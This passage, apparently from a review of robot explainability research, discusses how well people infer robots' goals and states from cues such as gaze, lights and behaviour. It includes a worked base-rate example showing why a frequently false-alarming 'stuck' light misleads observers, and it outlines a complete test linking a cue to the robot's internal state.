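A person may predict one movement correctly by luck, so some researchers also ask about the process behind the robot's behaviour. In *Can You See How I Learn?* (2025), Hilpert, Hou and colleagues showed 34 people clips of two simulated robots learning by reinforcement. One cleaned a room without breaking the vases, and the other pushed a box of medicine across a table. The clips came from successive stages of real training. After each one, people estimated how much of the task the robot had learned and answered questions about its goals, knowledge, decisions and way of learning.

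People's estimates rose as the robots improved. They also judged correctly that the cleaning robot learned faster at first and that this later reversed. The experiment compares an actual state of a learning system with what people believed about it, which few of the other methods do. However, learning progress is unusually easy to see, because a robot that has learned more breaks fewer vases. The robots had no added cue, so the experiment shows what people can infer from behaviour alone.

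People were less reliable when explaining the process behind the behaviour. Hilpert and colleagues found that they tended to explain the robots in human terms, such as remembering where things were. In an earlier round of interviews, one explanation was that the robot wanted to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although its reward did not include safety. The interviewers may have encouraged such answers by asking what was going on in the robot's "brain". People who watched the training in short clips made about three times as many statements as those who watched it in one piece.

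It also helps to ask people separately what the robot did and why. In *For You, Not for Everyone* (2026), a robot tutor changed how it delivered critical feedback when another person was nearby, but did not explain the change to the learner. All 20 learners in this group reported that the robot had looked around, but only 12 believed it had noticed the other person. Asking only about the movement would have produced a perfect score. In the group whose robot did not adapt, six of 20 learners also reported that it looked around, and one of them thought it was attending to the learner's paper. Without this group, the researchers could not have known that some people report such a movement even when the robot isn't adapting.

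### Reaction times and ascribed intentions

People can't always report what influenced them, so psychologists also use indirect measures. One is gaze cueing, the tendency to respond faster to a target that a face has just looked towards. The effect is often tiny. In the first experiment of *I See What You Mean*, people took 449 milliseconds to respond when the face had looked towards the target and 458 when it had looked away. The effect was twice as strong for a human face as for a robot's.

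Results with robots have been inconsistent. *Examining joint attention with the use of humanoid robots*, a review, describes a study that found no effect for two robots, but that study had only eight trials with a cue, too few to settle the question. In another study, the effect of the same robot face depended on whether people believed a program or a human was controlling it. Chaminade and Okka (2013), in *Comparing the effect of humanoid and human face*, found that people responded faster when the robot NAO had turned its head towards the target, even though the direction of the turn did not predict where the target would appear.

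People thus followed an uninformative cue, which makes gaze cueing a weak test of readability. In *Humans Can't Resist Robot Eyes*, Onnasch, Kostadinova and Schweidler (2022) showed people drawings of robot eyes, which had no camera or controller behind them. The drawings shifted people's attention, while photographs of human eyes, surprisingly, did not. Onnasch and colleagues interpret the shift as a reflex. But the eyes pointed to the correct one of eight locations in 80% of trials, so people also had good reason to follow them deliberately. Either way, the experiment measured where people attended, not what they thought the robot would do.

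The InStance test is a questionnaire that measures whether people take the "intentional stance" towards a robot. This is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues introduced the test in *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?* (2019), using the robot iCub. It contains 34 scenes, each told in three photographs, with a slider below between a mechanical explanation, such as a calibration, and a mental one, such as curiosity. The 106 participants leaned towards mechanical explanations overall but chose a substantial number of mental ones.

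The slider has no correct position, because the researchers invented the scenes and digitally edited some of the photographs. Marchesi and colleagues point out that people can adopt the intentional stance towards a robot that has no real intentions. A high score might therefore come from someone who predicts robots well or from someone who badly overestimates them. Belkaid reports that scores rose after people watched a film with a robot that an operator controlled remotely, so any intentions behind the robot's behaviour were the operator's.

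The slider also makes people choose between mechanical and mental explanations, which they may not want to do. *The Intentional Stance Test-2*, which describes a later version of the test, acknowledges that the two may not be opposites. For example, someone could reasonably say that R5, the robot that shows its plan on a screen, was looking for people because a program had activated its search for heat.

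### Films, live robots and hidden operators

The setting can affect a score more than the cue does. When Schreiter and colleagues moved their study from an online survey to a museum, the average share of correct answers fell by 30 percentage points. Their two kinds of cue, the small humanoid and the light strip, differed by only 13 points (55% against 42%). A mediocre cue tested online could therefore easily outscore a better one tested in public. The two settings differed in more than the robot's physical presence, since online viewers could replay each video, while museum visitors saw each signal live in groups of 5 to 30.

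Wallkötter and colleagues consider tests during real interaction the gold standard, because an observer can give a cue full attention, while someone working with the robot has to divide their attention. Yet they list ten papers in which participants only observed and eight in which participants worked with a robot or another AI system. They attribute the difference to the extra effort interaction studies take.

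A test with a live robot is still incomplete if a hidden operator controls the robot, a method researchers call the Wizard of Oz, because this removes the internal state that people are supposed to read. In some of the museum trials, for example, a forklift blocked the robot's path. The robot's own software might sometimes have missed the forklift, or detected an obstacle where there was none. The study could not measure how often such errors would happen, or how they would affect people who trusted the signal.

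### A light that everyone understands

Suppose a delivery robot has a light that means "stuck". The software switches it on in 90% of the moments when the robot is stuck and, by mistake, in 10% of the moments when it is not. The robot is stuck 5% of the time. In 1,000 randomly chosen moments:

- the robot is stuck in 50, and the light is on in 45 of them
- the robot is not stuck in 950, and the light is on in 95 of them

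The light is therefore on 140 times, and the robot is stuck in 45 of those cases:

P(stuck | light on) = 45 / (45 + 95) = 0.32

Someone who sees the light and concludes that the robot is stuck will be wrong about two times out of three, even though everyone knows what the light means. Better recognition would mislead more people. If everyone understood the light, 95 of the 140 signals would lead to a false belief, compared with about 73 if only 77% of passers-by understood it, as with the red error light in the study by Schreiter and colleagues.

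A single accuracy figure is a poor summary when a state is rare. This light matches the robot's state in 900 of the 1,000 moments, so a manufacturer could truthfully call it 90% accurate, but a broken light that never came on would match it in 950. Engineers should report separately how often the light misses a stuck robot and how often it comes on when the robot is not stuck. False alarms are the main problem here. For the light to be right 90% of the times it comes on, they would have to fall from 10% to about 0.5% of the moments when the robot is not stuck.

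An experiment can easily hide the problem. If the robot is stuck in half of the researchers' clips, it will be stuck 90% of the times the same light appears (0.45 out of 0.50). Viewers will learn to trust the light and will do very well when tested on their predictions. That trust would be misplaced on the street, where the robot is seldom stuck.

The light still carries some information. When it is on, the probability that the robot is stuck rises from 5% to 32%, and when it is off, the probability falls to 0.6%. That could be good enough for an employee who only has to glance at a camera image, but not for a pedestrian who sees the light, assumes the robot can't move and steps in front of it.

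### Testing the whole chain

A complete test starts by changing the robot's internal state while the scene stays the same. For example, engineers could place an arm in front of two cups and set its goal to the left cup in half of the runs and the right cup in the others. If a trained network controls the arm, they would have to change the network's hidden states, as Buurmeijer and colleagues did to make an arm choose a banana over a fork. Overwriting a driving model's written decision is the same kind of intervention.

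The engineers then check that both the cue and the cup the arm takes change with the goal. If the arm still takes the same cup as before, they have altered a state that doesn't control the action, and a cue that displays that state won't help anyone predict what the robot will do.

Next, one group of observers watches recordings that stop before the arm's movement reveals the goal, and predicts which cup the robot will take. A second group watches the same recordings with the cue hidden. Since the scene is identical in every run, the second group should be right about half the time. If it does better, something else is revealing the goal, such as a slight early turn of the wrist.

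The expected result for the first group follows from the two links. Let a be the share of runs in which the cue matches the goal, and r the share of cases in which observers read the cue as intended. If the arm always pursues its goal and observers always choose one of the two cups:

share of correct predictions = a × r + (1 − a) × (1 − r)

The second term covers people who misread a wrong cue and so end up with the right cup. If a is 0.9 and r is 0.8, the result is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74, or 24 percentage points better than without the cue. If the cue matches the goal only half the time, the result is 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.50, the same as without the cue. Recognition is still 80%, so a test of recognition alone would give both robots the same score.

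Such an experiment would need only about 60 people in each group, each making one prediction, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 74% accuracy. A third group could see cues taken from other runs, which look just as lively but are unrelated to the current goal. If this group is as confident as the first, observers cannot tell a good cue from a bad one.

The engineers also need recordings from ordinary use to measure how common each state is and how often the cue follows the state when the robot chooses its own goal. Setting the goal by hand shows only that the cue can follow the state, so a cue could pass that experiment and still fail in the same way as the "stuck" light.

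### How often researchers have tested both links

In their review, Wallkötter and colleagues define a robot as explainable if it gives information about its inner workings from which an observer can infer how or why it behaves as it does. But their three main kinds of measure, trust, robustness and efficiency, all concern the person or the task, and none compares the cue with the robot's internal state. They included only papers with an autonomous robot or character, so many of the systems must have had internal states to show. Yet only a small fraction of the papers dealt with how the system selects what to make explainable, and most of those gave too little detail for the reviewers to analyse.

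Their search ended in 2019, and more recent experiments have mostly included only one half of the test. Cohen and colleagues kept the robot's path the same within each scenario but chose which signals went with which clips themselves, and Bector and colleagues also set their robot arm's movements by hand. Hilpert and colleagues compared people's estimates with real learning progress but had no cue they could add or remove. Buurmeijer and colleagues changed a robot's choice by intervening inside the network but had no observers.

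The older experiments with R5 came closer to a complete test because they combined a computed cue with a comparison group. But the researchers did not ask for predictions or vary the robot's plan while keeping the scene the same. The work on Sophie's gaze also used a computed cue, but it measured how people taught, not whether they could predict the next action.

Many of these teams could add the missing half without starting again. A team with a computed cue could show its recordings to people online and ask them for predictions. A team that has tested scripted cues could run the robot's own software during the same tasks and record when the software would have triggered each cue.
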